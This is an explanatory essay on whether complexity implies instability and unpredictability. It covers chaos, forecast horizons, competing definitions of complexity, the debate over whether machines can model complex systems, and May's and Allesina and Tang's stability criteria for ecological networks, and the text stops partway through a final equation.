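# Stable behaviour in complex systems, and whether complexity requires instability

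## What stability, chaos and prediction mean

A complex system has many parts that interact, with feedback and without full central control, to produce order in the system as a whole. Standard examples are ecosystems, cities, brains, power grids and the Earth's climate, though researchers disagree about what else makes a system complex. People often infer that because such a system is complex, it is unstable, and therefore impossible to predict.

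Versions of this inference also appear in the research literature. In *Predictability of Complex Systems*, a review of how accurate forecasts can in principle become, Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) write that complex systems "possess inherent unpredictability, otherwise, they would not be called complex systems". Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, use unpredictability as the measure of complexity, so that a purely random sequence counts as highly complex. They add that this leaves out much of what other people mean by complexity. On their usage the conclusion is true by definition, so someone still has to show that a particular forest or market is unpredictable. Xu and colleagues are less one-sided in their list of typical features of complex systems. Under nonlinearity, they note that a small difference in input may produce a huge difference in outcome, but also that a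 large difference in input may leave the outcome nearly the same.

Much of the confusion arises because "unstable" and "predict" each cover several properties, and a system can have one of them without the others.

### The ball in the landscape

The state space of a system is the set of all states it can be in. If two numbers describe a lake, say the amounts of algae and fish, its state space is a plane and its condition today is a point on that plane. The lake's history is a path through the space. An attractor is a set of states to which the system returns after small disturbances. It can be a point, a cycle or a chaotic set. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system ends up on that attractor.

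Textbooks usually draw this as a ball on a hilly surface. The ball's position is the state, the valley bottoms are attractors, and each valley up to its ridges is a basin. A regime is a characteristic pattern of behaviour that lasts much longer than the system's ordinary fluctuations. In the picture, the ball jiggles but stays in one valley. A regime shift is a large, abrupt and lasting change from one regime to another, as when fertiliser turns a clear lake murky and the lake stays murky after the fertiliser stops. The ball moves to another valley either because a knock carries it over a ridge or because the valley under it flattens out.

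*Climbing Escher's stairs* (Rodríguez-Sánchez, van Nes and Scheffer, 2020) sets out the precise meaning of this picture and its limits. The slope at each place gives the speed of change, so the ball has no inertia and does not overshoot as it moves downhill. Suppose two variables change according to dx/dt = f(x, y) and dy/dt = g(x, y). A surface with the right slopes exists only if ∂f/∂y = ∂g/∂x everywhere, which means that y must affect the growth of x exactly as x affects the growth of y. Predators and prey break this condition because prey increase the growth of predators, while predators reduce the growth of prey. Most systems with two or more variables break it somewhere. In a system that cycles, the ball would have to roll downhill all the way round a loop and arrive back at its starting height, as on the impossible staircases that M. C. Escher drew. The paper offers a method for computing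 an approximate surface, together with a map of its error in each region.

The picture of a ball settling in a valley also fits a chaotic attractor poorly, because the state never comes to rest at a lowest point. A valley with a flat floor avoids this problem, but it doesn't show how the state moves across the floor, which is usually what a forecaster wants to know.

Even where an exact surface exists, intuition from hills and valleys fails in many dimensions. Zhang and Strogatz (2021), in *Basins with Tentacles*, simulated 83 identical oscillators in a ring, each pulled towards the rhythm of its two neighbours. This ring has many attractors, which differ in how many full twists the phases make around it. They first pushed the ring away from an attractor in 1,000 random directions and measured how far it went before leaving the basin. The distances were similar, as though each basin were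 a compact box. But when they started the ring from random states, nearly all the states that led to a given attractor lay well outside its supposed box. Together, the boxes would fill no more than 10⁻³⁴ of the state space. Zhang and Strogatz compare the basins to octopuses, with a small head around the attractor and long tentacles that hold almost all the volume.

Groisman (2026), in *The tentacles landscape*, has since proved this for a ring with a slightly different coupling rule, in which all motion runs exactly downhill on an energy surface. The largest ball that fits inside the basin of the untwisted attractor has a radius of π/√2, about 2.2, for any number n of oscillators. A typical point in the same basin lies about 1.81√n from the attractor, which is 181 for 10,000 oscillators. So a fairly small push in an unlucky direction can move the ring to another attractor, while a huge random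 push may land it in the same basin. Testing a system with small disturbances near its usual state gives hardly any information about the size of its basin.

### Four things called stability

A state is locally stable if small disturbances to it die out, even if larger ones do not. A house of cards is locally stable because the cards settle again after a faint tremor, but a draught still knocks it down.

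A system is robust if it keeps its structure or function under a stated range of disturbances. An electricity grid may be robust to the loss of any one power line but fail when two go down together, so a claim that the grid is robust is incomplete unless it specifies the disturbances.

A regime persists if it lasts a long time, which can happen for several reasons. Disturbances may die out, no sufficiently large disturbance may have arrived yet, or the system may be leaving the regime too slowly for anyone to have noticed. A long record alone is not enough to determine which reason applies.

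Thermodynamic equilibrium, the condition in which no net flows of energy or matter remain, has little to do with steadiness in the everyday sense. A living cell takes in nutrients and gives off waste and heat, and its internal composition stays within narrow limits for as long as those flows continue. If they stop, the cell moves towards equilibrium and dies. Xu and colleagues make the same observation about cities, which need a constant supply of energy, water and food. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) describes the climate as a system that uneven sunlight keeps out of equilibrium but that still tends towards a steady state. "Far from equilibrium", a common phrase in accounts of complex systems, means only that a system depends on continuing flows, not that it is about to change.

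### Chaos in a single variable

The logistic map is a one-line model of a population from one year to the next:

x → rx(1 − x)

Here x is the population as a fraction of the largest possible one, and r sets the growth rate. The factor x represents reproduction and 1 − x represents crowding. For r above 1, the population has a non-zero resting value of 1 − 1/r, and each step multiplies a small deviation from that value by 2 − r. Small deviations therefore die out when r is between 1 and 3.

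| r | Long-run behaviour | Fate of a small error | Lyapunov exponent λ per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | settles at about 0.643 | shrinks by a fifth each step | −0.22 |
| 3.2 | alternates between about 0.513 and 0.799 | shrinks to 16% over two steps | −0.92 |
| 3.9 | chaotic, never settles or repeats | grows until it is as large as the fluctuations | about +0.5 |

At r = 3.2 the resting value still exists, at 0.6875, but errors around it now grow by 20% a step, and the population settles into the two-value cycle. The cycle is locally stable, although no single value is. At r = 3.9 a population that starts at 0.5 goes to 0.975, then 0.095, 0.335, 0.869 and 0.443, and continues without a repeating pattern.

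Chaos is bounded deterministic behaviour in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. "Deterministic" means that the rule contains no chance, and "bounded" means that the state stays within a finite range. In the logistic map at r = 3.9, for example, once the population is between 0.095 and 0.975 it stays there, even though paths that start close together move apart.

The map can be chaotic, but it has only one variable, so it has no interacting parts and nobody would call it a complex system. Groisman's ring can have any number of interacting parts, yet it is never chaotic, because every path runs downhill to a state of rest. Chaos and complexity are therefore separate properties, and showing that a system has one is not evidence that it has the other. Stability also depends on the conditions a system is under. The map's behaviour is steady, cyclic or chaotic depending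 on the value of a single number in its equation.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average exponential rate at which two neighbouring paths separate. If the error in the starting state is δ₀, then after a time t it is roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ₀e^(λt)

For the logistic map, λ is the long-run average of ln|r(1 − 2x)| along the path. A negative value means that neighbouring paths come together, and a positive one, for bounded motion, is the usual sign of chaos. Setting the error equal to the largest one a forecaster will tolerate, Δ, gives the forecast horizon:

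T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

If λ is 0.5 per step, close to the value for the map at r = 3.9, an initial error of 10⁻⁶ and a tolerance of 0.1 give a horizon of 2 × ln(100,000), or about 23 steps. An instrument a thousand times more precise adds 2 × ln(1,000), or about 14 steps, and a further thousandfold improvement adds another 14. The sound part of the claim that chaos defeats prediction is that greater precision adds very little time, because the horizon grows only with the logarithm of precision.

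The formula describes an average, and the horizon can vary a good deal from one starting state to another. Boffetta and colleagues measured this variation in the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables. At one setting the horizon averaged 10.8 time units, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. At another setting, where calm stretches alternate with bursts, it averaged 8.2, with a standard deviation of about 4.4.

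More seriously, the formula holds only while errors are tiny, and it gives the same horizon whichever part of the system one wants to predict. Boffetta and colleagues show this with a chaotic variable that feeds, at a strength of only 10⁻⁵, into a pair of variables that otherwise just rotate. The whole system has a λ of about ln 2. With an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives a horizon of about 30 steps, which is right for the chaotic variable. For the rotating pair, the error soon stops growing exponentially and increases only with the square root of time, so it stays within the same tolerance for about a hundred million steps. The physical counterpart is a small asteroid that moves chaotically between two planets. Nobody can predict the asteroid's position far ahead, but its tiny pull hardly affects forecasts for the planets.

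The atmosphere is more like this example than like the logistic map. Its λ is large because small-scale convection is fast and chaotic, yet forecasts of large-scale weather work for about ten days, as Boffetta and colleagues point out. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* explains that λ reflects the fastest process in the system, whereas large errors grow at the pace of the largest motions. Both works therefore use a finite-size Lyapunov exponent. To calculate it, one picks an error size, measures how long an error of that size takes on average to double, and divides ln 2 by that time. The result depends on the size chosen, so coarse and fine forecasts of the same system can have quite different horizons.

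A system without chaos can still be hard to predict. In Groisman's ring, a randomly chosen state lies close to the boundaries of many basins, so a small error in the initial state can make the predicted final state wrong, even though every attractor in the ring is stable.

### Four targets of prediction

A forecaster may want to predict a system's exact path, the statistics of its typical behaviour, bounds it will not cross, or when its present regime will end. Weather and climate forecasting includes all four.

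Forecasting next Tuesday's weather means predicting the exact path the atmosphere will take. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit on such forecasts to a 1966 report, in which errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere. Later estimates changed the two-week limit only modestly. According to one, reducing the error in the starting data to a tenth of today's level would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

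Vonich and Hakim dispute that the limit is so firm. They ran GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, from 732 starting times in 2020 and repeatedly adjusted each starting state to bring the forecast closer to what the atmosphere actually did. Errors at ten days fell by 86% on average. In a subset of 61 cases with a longer adjustment window, some skill remained at 33 days. These are hindcasts, since the adjustment requires knowing the outcome, and nobody yet knows how to find such starting states in real time. When the researchers fed the adjusted states into a different model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at only 21%, so much of the gain probably comes from correcting GraphCast's own faults. The work still weakens the case for a fixed two-week limit.

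Chaos limits predictions of climate, meaning averages and frequencies over many years, much less than it limits forecasts of individual days. At r = 4 the logistic map is chaotic and errors double every step on average, yet the long-run mean of x is 1/2 from almost every starting value. Similarly, we can predict that next January in Oslo will be colder than July, even though we cannot predict the temperature on a given day that month. Such statistics hold only while the conditions that produce them persist. Lohmann points out that greenhouse gas levels are now changing as fast as most parts of the Earth system can respond, or faster. The climate therefore lags behind the steady state that present conditions would eventually produce, and averages from the past record describe conditions that no longer exist.

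Bounds require less knowledge than statistics do, and a forecaster can sometimes state them with near certainty. For example, values in the chaotic logistic map stay between 0.095 and 0.975. Similarly, a forecaster who can't predict the temperature in Oslo six months ahead can still rule out 80 °C, because sunlight supplies a limited amount of energy.

Predicting the end of a regime is a separate problem, and skill at predicting the other targets does not carry over to it. Lohmann's main example is the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. Several research groups have searched its record for signs that it is recovering more and more slowly from disturbances, which can precede a tipping point. Such signs are most reliable when a system closely follows a slowly changing steady state, which today's climate does not do. Lohmann adds that even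 definitive evidence of slower recovery would not show which of several alternative states comes next. Researchers also cannot easily test the method on earlier cases, as they could with earthquakes or market crashes, because nobody has yet observed human emissions pushing a climate system of this size past a tipping point.

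## What definitions of complexity require

Some definitions of a complex system explicitly mention instability. *Complexity in chemistry* (*Science*, 1999) counts a system as complex if its development is very sensitive to starting conditions or small disturbances, if it has many independent interacting parts, or if it can develop along several pathways. Any one of these is enough, so a system with many independent interacting parts qualifies even if it behaves steadily.

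*Simple Lessons from Complexity*, published in *Science* the same year, distinguishes complexity from chaos. It defines complexity as "structure with variations", as in a living organism, whose many different parts all develop from the same genetic code. It defines chaos as sensitive dependence on initial conditions and describes it as very common. These definitions allow for complex systems that are not chaotic.

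The most detailed list that includes chaos comes from Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), a book by an AI entrepreneur and a philosopher. They give complex systems seven features:

- The system evolves, so that parts, and even kinds of part, come and go.
- Different kinds of part interact in different ways, and a part's role can change.
- Several of the basic forces of physics act at once.
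- The system is non-ergodic, which means that averages over its possible states do not reveal the path it will take.
- An energy source drives the system and keeps it from settling into equilibrium.
- The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
- The system is chaotic.

Landgrebe and Smith have since written that any one of these features makes a system complex, and that what they call a "logic system" has none of them. By that rule, chaos is sufficient for complexity but not necessary. The rule is hard to apply. Their example of a logic system is a nuclear reactor, which in their view becomes complex when it gets out of control. But a reactor in normal operation has an energy source that keeps it from equilibrium, so it should already count as complex. An accident changes whether anyone can predict and steer the reactor, and that seems to decide the classification.

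*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates the position with a list of properties that includes the absence of a stable phase space (another term for state space) but does not name chaos. A lake's state space, for example, changes when a new species arrives, because describing the lake then takes one more number. Such changes can be years apart, and the lake may behave steadily in between.

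### Whether chaos is necessary or sufficient

In *What is a complex system?*, Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner (2011) reviewed earlier definitions and found none that all disciplines accept. They argue that chaos and nonlinear dynamics are neither necessary nor sufficient for complexity. According to them, a complex system must have many elements whose disordered interactions produce robust organisation and memory. In a flock of birds, for example, no bird directs the others and each keeps adjusting to its neighbours, yet the flock stays together when the wind buffets it or a few birds drop out. If robust order is necessary, a system whose order was destroyed by every disturbance could not be complex.

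The case against defining complexity by chaos rests on three arguments of unequal strength. One is that a pendulum that loses energy to friction and receives a regular push can swing chaotically, but it has a single moving part and few people would call it complex. Like the logistic map, this example shows that chaos is not sufficient for complexity, but it doesn't show whether complex systems must be chaotic.

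Ladyman and Wiesner argue in their 2020 book, *What Is a Complex System?*, that complex systems need not be chaotic. According to Henschen's (2021) review of the book, *Complexity Features, (Putative) Truisms, and the Ising Model*, their argument is that chaos is a property of deterministic systems, and many complex systems are not deterministic. This is correct under the strict definition of chaos. But small disturbances can also grow in a system that contains chance, and Heylighen, Cilliers and Gershenson write in *Complexity and Philosophy* that complex systems need not be deterministic to behave chaotically. The argument therefore doesn't rule out the broader claim that disturbances grow in all complex systems. Refuting that claim requires an example of a complex system in which disturbances die out.

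The remaining argument concerns linear systems with feedback. In a linear system, each part changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of the states of all the parts:

dx/dt = Ax

Here x is the list of states and A is the table of weights. The parts can feed back on one another through A as much as one likes. Now take two paths, x and y, that start close together. The gap between them follows

d(x − y)/dt = A(x − y)

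which is the same equation that the paths themselves follow. If small gaps grow exponentially, then some of the states grow exponentially too, and the motion is not bounded. A linear system with a finite number of parts therefore cannot be chaotic, whatever feedback it has.

This shows that feedback does not have to produce chaos. It is less clear that any linear system of this kind is complex, because a stable one settles to a single resting state and cannot have alternative regimes. Systems that involve chance are better candidates for being both linear and complex. If a system has n parts that can each be on or off, and the odds of each change depend only on the present state, then the probabilities of its 2ⁿ possible states follow a linear equation, even when the parts influence one another in complicated ways. So whether the equations are linear depends partly on what one chooses to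 describe. According to Henschen, Ladyman and Wiesner draw a similar distinction, holding that nonlinear equations are neither necessary nor sufficient for complexity, but that the parts must together do something that differs from the sum of what each does alone.

Heylighen and colleagues think that the attention paid to chaos theory has given people the wrong idea of how complex systems are built. They write that most natural ones are quite robust and "not perpetually balanced on a knife's edge". They point out that feedback can amplify a small fluctuation until it affects the whole system, but can also suppress a large disturbance. They offer no survey of cases, so their claim about robustness is an informed judgement and cannot replace field records. Despite this robustness, they consider the behaviour of the whole very difficult to predict, although not random.

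They also claim that evolved systems such as brains are much more robust than designed ones such as computers, because evolution leaves reserves and keeps producing new arrangements. Which is more robust depends on the disturbance. A brain can lose many cells and keep working, whereas a computer may fail if one component breaks. But a computer restarts after a month without power, and a brain doesn't survive ten minutes without oxygen.

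### Conditions and products

In *Measuring complexity*, Wiesner and Ladyman (2020) replace the single list of features with two: conditions for complexity and the products that arise from them. The conditions are many elements, many interactions, disorder, feedback and non-equilibrium. The products are nonlinearity, self-organisation, robustness of order, nested structure, robustness of function, adaptive behaviour, modularity and memory. The last four occur only in systems that are alive or serve a function. On this scheme, a complex system has all of the conditions and at least one of the products.

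Wiesner and Ladyman use "non-equilibrium" to mean that the system is open to its surroundings. Such a system can still be steady, as a living cell is. Suppose that a molecule has three shapes, A, B and C, and that a supply of fuel biases its changes. At each step it moves one place round the loop from A to B to C and back to A, forwards with probability 0.6 and backwards with probability 0.4. In the long run it spends a third of its time in each shape. It is not in equilibrium, because more changes go forwards than backwards. The net flow across each link is one fifteenth of a change per step. Yet the pattern is stable. If a large batch of these molecules starts in shape A, the imbalance shrinks to about 53% of its size at each step, and less than 0.2% of it remains after ten steps.

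Robustness is less clearly required in this scheme than in the earlier paper. Since one product is enough, a system could in principle count as complex because it is nonlinear, without any robust order. But Henschen quotes the book as holding that any kind of order needs some kind of robustness, which seems to make robustness necessary for every system that organises itself. Kinney, in *What Is a Complex System?*, another review of the book, also reads it as making robustness necessary, along with numerous parts, feedback and self-organisation. On Kinney's reading, disorder is not necessary, although *Measuring complexity* lists it among the conditions. Kinney reasonably asks for a more precise account of which conditions are necessary.

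Kinney also quotes the book as saying that "robustness is only ever within a particular regime". One of the book's measures of robustness is how long a system takes to return to a steady state after a disturbance, which measures local stability. So even if robustness is part of what makes a system complex, we cannot infer from it how long the system's present regime will last.

### A magnet as a test case

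Henschen mainly objects that Ladyman and Wiesner's book offers necessary conditions for complexity but no sufficient ones. They hold that the division between complex and non-complex systems exists in nature, and Henschen thinks this claim needs both kinds of condition. He also finds it striking that their list leaves out chaos, because many physicists and engineers mention it first when asked what makes a system complex. Such answers are evidence about how people use the word, but they don't show that all the systems people have in mind are chaotic, and Henschen's own test case is not chaotic.

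Physicists use the Ising model to study magnets, mixtures of liquid and vapour, and alloys. It is a grid of sites, each pointing up or down. Neighbouring sites have less energy when they point the same way, and heat makes sites flip at random. At low temperatures most sites point the same way, and at high temperatures they show no overall pattern. At a critical temperature in between, patches of matching sites occur at every size.

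Many physicists regard the systems that this model describes as complex, and Henschen checks them against the features of complexity that the book lists. The systems have many interacting sites, and each site's next state depends on its neighbours' present states, so there is feedback. They also have nonlinear behaviour, nested structure and a history. Other features are doubtful or missing. All the sites are of one kind. The patterns arise without a central controller, but only if someone outside the system sets the temperature, and Ladyman and Wiesner seem to deny that such order is spontaneous. The systems are in equilibrium at a constant temperature and leave equilibrium only when the temperature changes abruptly.

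Treating the rule in *Measuring complexity* as a sufficient condition resolves Henschen's complaint but has an odd consequence. A magnet at constant temperature would not be complex, but it would become complex for a while if heated quickly, and then stop being complex.

Henschen adds that these systems are hardly robust, because a slight change in temperature destroys the patches of every size. This is true at the critical temperature, but well below it the order is robust. If a small patch of sites flips against the majority, the surrounding sites soon flip it back. The same model, with the same number of parts and the same interactions, can be robust or fragile depending on one external setting, the temperature. In a passage Henschen quotes, Ladyman and Wiesner acknowledge that the seeming contradiction between the robustness of complex systems and the instability of systems near a tipping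 point "remains unresolved". Some researchers place complexity itself at a boundary between order and chaos, which would make fragile cases like the model at its critical temperature typical.

### Whether anyone can model a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith use their definition to argue that no machine will ever match human intelligence. They say that reproducing a system's behaviour in software requires a mathematical model that predicts the behaviour, and that no such model is possible for a complex system. They mean that the model is mathematically impossible, just as no algorithm can decide for every computer program whether it will eventually stop, so better data or faster hardware would not help. Since they consider the human brain and nervous system a complex system, they conclude that nobody can reproduce it in software. They also reject every other route to a machine that matches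 human intelligence.

On their account, engineered systems are different because engineers build them from models that already predict how they will behave. They include AI models in this group because, they say, an AI model behaves deterministically once its developers have trained and deployed it. But deterministic systems such as the logistic map can be chaotic, so determinism does not show that an AI model behaves steadily or that anyone can predict its output without running it.

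Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith treat complex systems as unpredictable almost by definition. If so, their claim that nobody can model a complex system is true but empty, and they have to show separately that the brain is complex in this sense. He also notes that the textbook they rely on calls complex systems "algorithmic" and rejects the view that they are incomprehensible. Landgrebe and Smith reply that "algorithmic" here refers to natural processes whose laws nobody can write down in full. Rapaport also argues that they have ruled out at most the kinds of model that people now know.

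Much also depends on how good a model has to be. Landgrebe and Smith require models that are "adequate and synoptic". Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, explains this as accurate enough to be reliable in the context where the model is needed. The same model can therefore be adequate for one purpose and useless for another. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, call a weather forecast a partial emulation of the weather. Such a forecast is enough to decide whether to close an airport tomorrow, but not to choose a dry day for a wedding next summer.

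Their argument about ergodicity, which the 2026 article puts at its formal core, is the part of their case that depends least on definitions. A system is ergodic if the average along one long path equals the average over all its possible states, weighted by how likely each state is. The logistic map at r = 4 is both chaotic and ergodic. Balls in a landscape with two deep valleys, one at position −1 and one at +1, form a system that is not ergodic if they receive only small knocks. A ball in the left valley has an average position of −1 for as long as it stays there, and a ball in the right valley has an average of +1. With equal numbers of balls in each valley, the average over all of them is 0, which is wrong for every ball. Each ball is still stable and easy to predict once someone has seen which valley it is in. This system fails to be ergodic because its two regimes, the valleys, are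 stable.

Landgrebe and Smith are concerned with harder cases, in which the possible states and their frequencies keep changing. A model fitted to past data then describes conditions that no longer hold, which is also Lohmann's worry about climate averages. This seriously limits prediction, but how much depends on how fast the system changes. If the frequencies take decades to shift, a model may be reliable for years. Anyone claiming that adequate models are impossible for a particular system would have to show that it changes too fast for the models' intended use.

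Simon also argues that although nobody can predict to the minute when a hurricane now at sea will reach land, researchers can build models that behave as hurricanes in general do. In the same way, a machine with human-level intelligence would not have to copy any particular person's brain. This is again the difference between an exact path and the statistics of typical behaviour. The hurricane example shows that a model can be good without predicting an individual case but, as Simon accepts, it has yet to be established that a good enough model of human intelligence exists.

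His other reply is that digital systems may have the seven features too. His examples include the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours, and a neural network during training. The network's parameters keep changing, and training can get stuck in one region of the possible settings, so it is not ergodic. Training may also pass close to the border between two basins, where a small difference decides where it ends up. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a logic system can imitate some of a complex system's output without becoming one. This answer only repeats their definition unless they name a measurement that would distinguish such an imitation from a complex system.

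### Six cases

The table applies four tests of complexity to six systems. The entries follow from the wording of each definition, except that Landgrebe and Smith themselves classify trained networks as logic systems.

| System | Sensitivity to small disturbances | Any of the seven features | Robust order from many parts | All the conditions and one product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a regular push | yes, at some settings | yes | no, too few parts | no, too few parts |
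| Gas in a sealed box at constant temperature | yes for molecules, no for pressure | unclear | no, it has no organisation | no, it is in equilibrium |
| Flock of birds | depends on the flock and the disturbance | yes | yes | yes |
| Living cell | depends on the disturbance | yes | yes | yes |
| Climate | yes for daily weather, much less for averages | yes | yes | yes |
| Trained neural network | depends on the network and its use | no, though Simon disagrees | unclear | depends on whether its output returns as input |

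Whether the gas counts as stable depends on which quantity is meant, so a plain yes or no about its sensitivity can mislead. Each collision between air molecules multiplies a small error in their directions by roughly a hundred. An error of one part in 10²⁰ therefore grows as large as the motion itself after about ten collisions, which take around a billionth of a second. But the pressure in a one-litre box stays constant to about one part in a hundred billion, because the random motions of some 10²² molecules average out.

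Much of the disagreement in the table is about how to use the word "complex". Everyone accepts that the pendulum can be chaotic and has one moving part, so the only question is whether to call it complex. The same goes for the magnet, whose behaviour physicists know in detail. Kinney suggests that "complex system" is a cluster concept, with clear examples such as a beehive but no set of conditions that settles every case. If he is right, the search for one correct definition will not end, and the stability of any particular system does not depend on which definition is chosen.

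Other disagreements are about facts, and no definition can settle them. It takes observation or experiment to find out whether a flock re-forms after a gust of wind, whether a small change to a network's input alters its output, or whether a model forecasts well enough for a given use. Whether adding parts and interactions tends to make a system unstable is also a factual question, and mathematicians can study it without deciding which systems to call complex.

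## Mathematical theory: does size make a system unstable?

In the mid-twentieth century most ecologists thought that communities with more species were more stable. Robert MacArthur gave a theoretical reason in 1955. According to the lecture notes *Lecture 4 Stability of large ecological communities*, he argued that a food web with many species has many channels through which energy can flow from resources to consumers, so if one fails, another can replace it. An owl that eats only voles starves when they disappear, but one that also eats mice and shrews may survive.

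This argument leaves out feedback. When voles become scarce, the grass they eat recovers, the mice that share the grass multiply, and the owls turn to the mice. More channels give a disturbance more routes back to the species where it began, and it may return larger.

### Gardner's random networks

Mark Gardner studied this possibility at the University of Illinois under the cybernetics researcher W. Ross Ashby. For *Critical Degenerateness in Large Linear Systems* (1968), he used a computer to generate random systems of two to ten variables. Each variable on its own would return to rest at a rate between 0.1 and 1.0. The effect of one variable on another was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. Gardner varied the share of zeros and tested whether each system as a whole returned to rest. One ten-variable system took about 1.25 minutes of computer time, so he could check only a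 small sample.

In systems of up to about six variables, the probability of stability rose smoothly as the share of missing links increased. In systems of seven or more, it rose abruptly. A ten-variable system went from almost certainly unstable to almost certainly stable when the share of its possible links that were missing passed about 85%. For a 75% chance of stability, a three-variable system needed 37% of its links to be missing, a six-variable system 74% and a ten-variable system 83%.

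Gardner explained the pattern with loops. If variable 1 affects variable 2, which affects variable 3, and nothing leads back, then variable 1 settles first, followed by variables 2 and 3, however strong the links are. The system can become unstable only if it contains a loop, and extra links create extra loops. Gardner and Ashby published their simulations in *Nature* in 1970. They could not determine what happens in systems of hundreds or thousands of variables, which were far too large for the computers of the time to simulate.

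### Eigenvalues and local stability

Suppose that S species have populations x₁ to x_S, which change according to dxᵢ/dt = fᵢ(x₁, …, x_S), and that the community is at an equilibrium. If y is the list of small deviations from that equilibrium, then to a first approximation

dy/dt = My, with Mᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ

M is the Jacobian matrix. The entry in row i and column j gives the effect of a small excess of species j on the growth of species i. The diagonal entries give each species' effect on itself.

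Some patterns of disturbance keep their proportions as they grow or shrink. Such a pattern v is an eigenvector of M, which means that Mv = λv for some number λ, its eigenvalue. Its size changes as e^(λt). If λ is complex, a + bi, the disturbance oscillates at a frequency set by b while its size changes as e^(at). Almost any small disturbance contains a little of every pattern, so the equilibrium is locally stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part and unstable if any has a positive real part.

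Two species that each recover at rate 1 on their own and affect each other with strength 1.2 can be stable or unstable together, depending on how they interact. If they help each other, the eigenvalues are 0.2 and −2.2. An excess of one species raises the other, which raises the first again, so the disturbance grows. If they compete, the eigenvalues are the same, because an excess of one species still reinforces itself, by suppressing its competitor. If one eats the other, the eigenvalues are −1 + 1.2i and −1 − 1.2i. Extra prey feed more predators, which then reduce the prey, so the disturbance oscillates and dies out. It would die out at the same rate if the links were ten times as strong.

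### May's criterion

In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, worked out what happens when S is large. He assumed that a community was already at an equilibrium, and he filled in its Jacobian matrix at random using four numbers:

- S is the number of species.
- d is the rate at which each species recovers on its own, so every diagonal entry is −d.
- C, the connectance, is the probability that any other entry is not zero.
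- σ is the typical strength of a link. It is the standard deviation of the non-zero entries, which are positive or negative with an average of zero.

May's criterion follows from a theorem called the circular law, which Baron (2026) states in its simplest form in *Random matrix theory*. If the entries of a large S × S matrix are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/S, its eigenvalues spread evenly over a disc of radius 1 around zero in the complex plane.

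May's entries have variance Cσ², because a fraction C of them have variance σ² and the rest are zero. They are therefore larger than the entries in the theorem by a factor of σ√(SC), and the disc is larger by the same factor. The diagonal entries then shift the whole disc to the left by d. The eigenvalues fill a disc of radius σ√(SC) centred at −d, and all of it lies to the left of zero when

σ√(SC) < d

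The square root appears because each species receives about SC effects of random sign, which partly cancel. The exact distribution of strengths doesn't matter as long as its mean is zero and its standard deviation is σ.

If d = 1, C = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, the radius with 100 species is 0.2 × √10, or 0.63. The rightmost eigenvalue is about −0.37, so the equilibrium is stable. With 400 species the radius is 0.2 × √40, or 1.26. The rightmost eigenvalue is about +0.26, so some disturbances grow. The equilibrium changes from stable to unstable at 250 species.

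The result is exact only in the limit of very large systems. With the average values from Gardner's ten-variable systems, the criterion predicts the switch at about 92% missing links, but he found it at about 85%.

May's conclusion troubled ecologists because it seemed to rule out communities that exist. But his criterion gives the probability that a randomly assembled network is stable, and a forest is not assembled at random, because species that could not live together there have already disappeared. Stable networks could be a tiny fraction of all possible networks and still make up most of those that ecologists observe.

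### How the effects are paired

May drew the effect of species i on species j independently of the effect of j on i. Forty years later Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, dropped this assumption. If ρ is the correlation between the two effects in a pair, the disc becomes an ellipse and the criterion becomes

σ√(SC)(1 + ρ) < d

In a predator–prey pair one effect is positive and the other is negative, so ρ is negative. With normally distributed strengths, ρ is −2/π, or about −0.64. In the worked example with 400 species, 1.26 shrinks to 0.46 and the equilibrium is stable. This change comes only from the pairing of the effects, since the number of species, the number of links and the spread of strengths are the same as before.

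The table applies Allesina and Tang's criteria to the worked example. The middle column shows how far the eigenvalues extend to the right of −d, and the system is stable only if this distance is less than 1.

| Pairs in the network | Reach of the eigenvalues with 400 species | Largest stable number of species |
|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey | 0.46 | 1,893 |
| Independent effects, as May assumed | 1.26 | 249 |
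| Competitors only | 1.99 | 99 |
| Half competitors, half mutual helpers | 2.07 | 93 |
| Mutual helpers only | 6.37 | 63 |

Communities whose species help each other are the least stable because their effects are all positive and don't cancel. The destabilising sum therefore grows in proportion to SC rather than to its square root.

Allesina and Tang checked their formulas against 1,000 random matrices for each case. At one setting, the formula for predators and prey gave a limit of 1,211 species, and the simulated matrices gave 1,201. When they replaced random feeding links with two standard models of who eats whom, the limit fell to 1,134 and 461. The realistic food webs were therefore less stable than random predator–prey networks, but more stable than May's networks, whose limit was 168.

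They also found that many weak links make a predator–prey network less stable, contrary to what many ecologists believed. For a given σ, a network with many weak links must also have some very strong ones. A strong effect is then often paired with a weak one, which brings ρ closer to zero.

Allesina and Tang conclude that predator–prey networks can be stable at any size if the pairs are tightly coupled. But for any fixed ρ above −1, increasing S while C and σ stay the same eventually violates the criterion. With 10,000 species, the worked example needs ρ below −0.84, so the two effects in each pair must be nearly equal and opposite.

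### What happens past the threshold

May's criterion applies to small disturbances around one equilibrium. It does not establish whether a community has an equilibrium at which every population is positive, or what happens to the community if the equilibrium is unstable. *Nonlinear Analogue of the May-Wigner Instability Transition* (Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko, 2015) points out that the species may continue to coexist in a repeating cycle, like that of the logistic map at r = 3.2, or in chaos.

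To study the whole state space, Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko added nonlinear interactions:

dxᵢ/dt = −dxᵢ + fᵢ(x₁, …, x_S)

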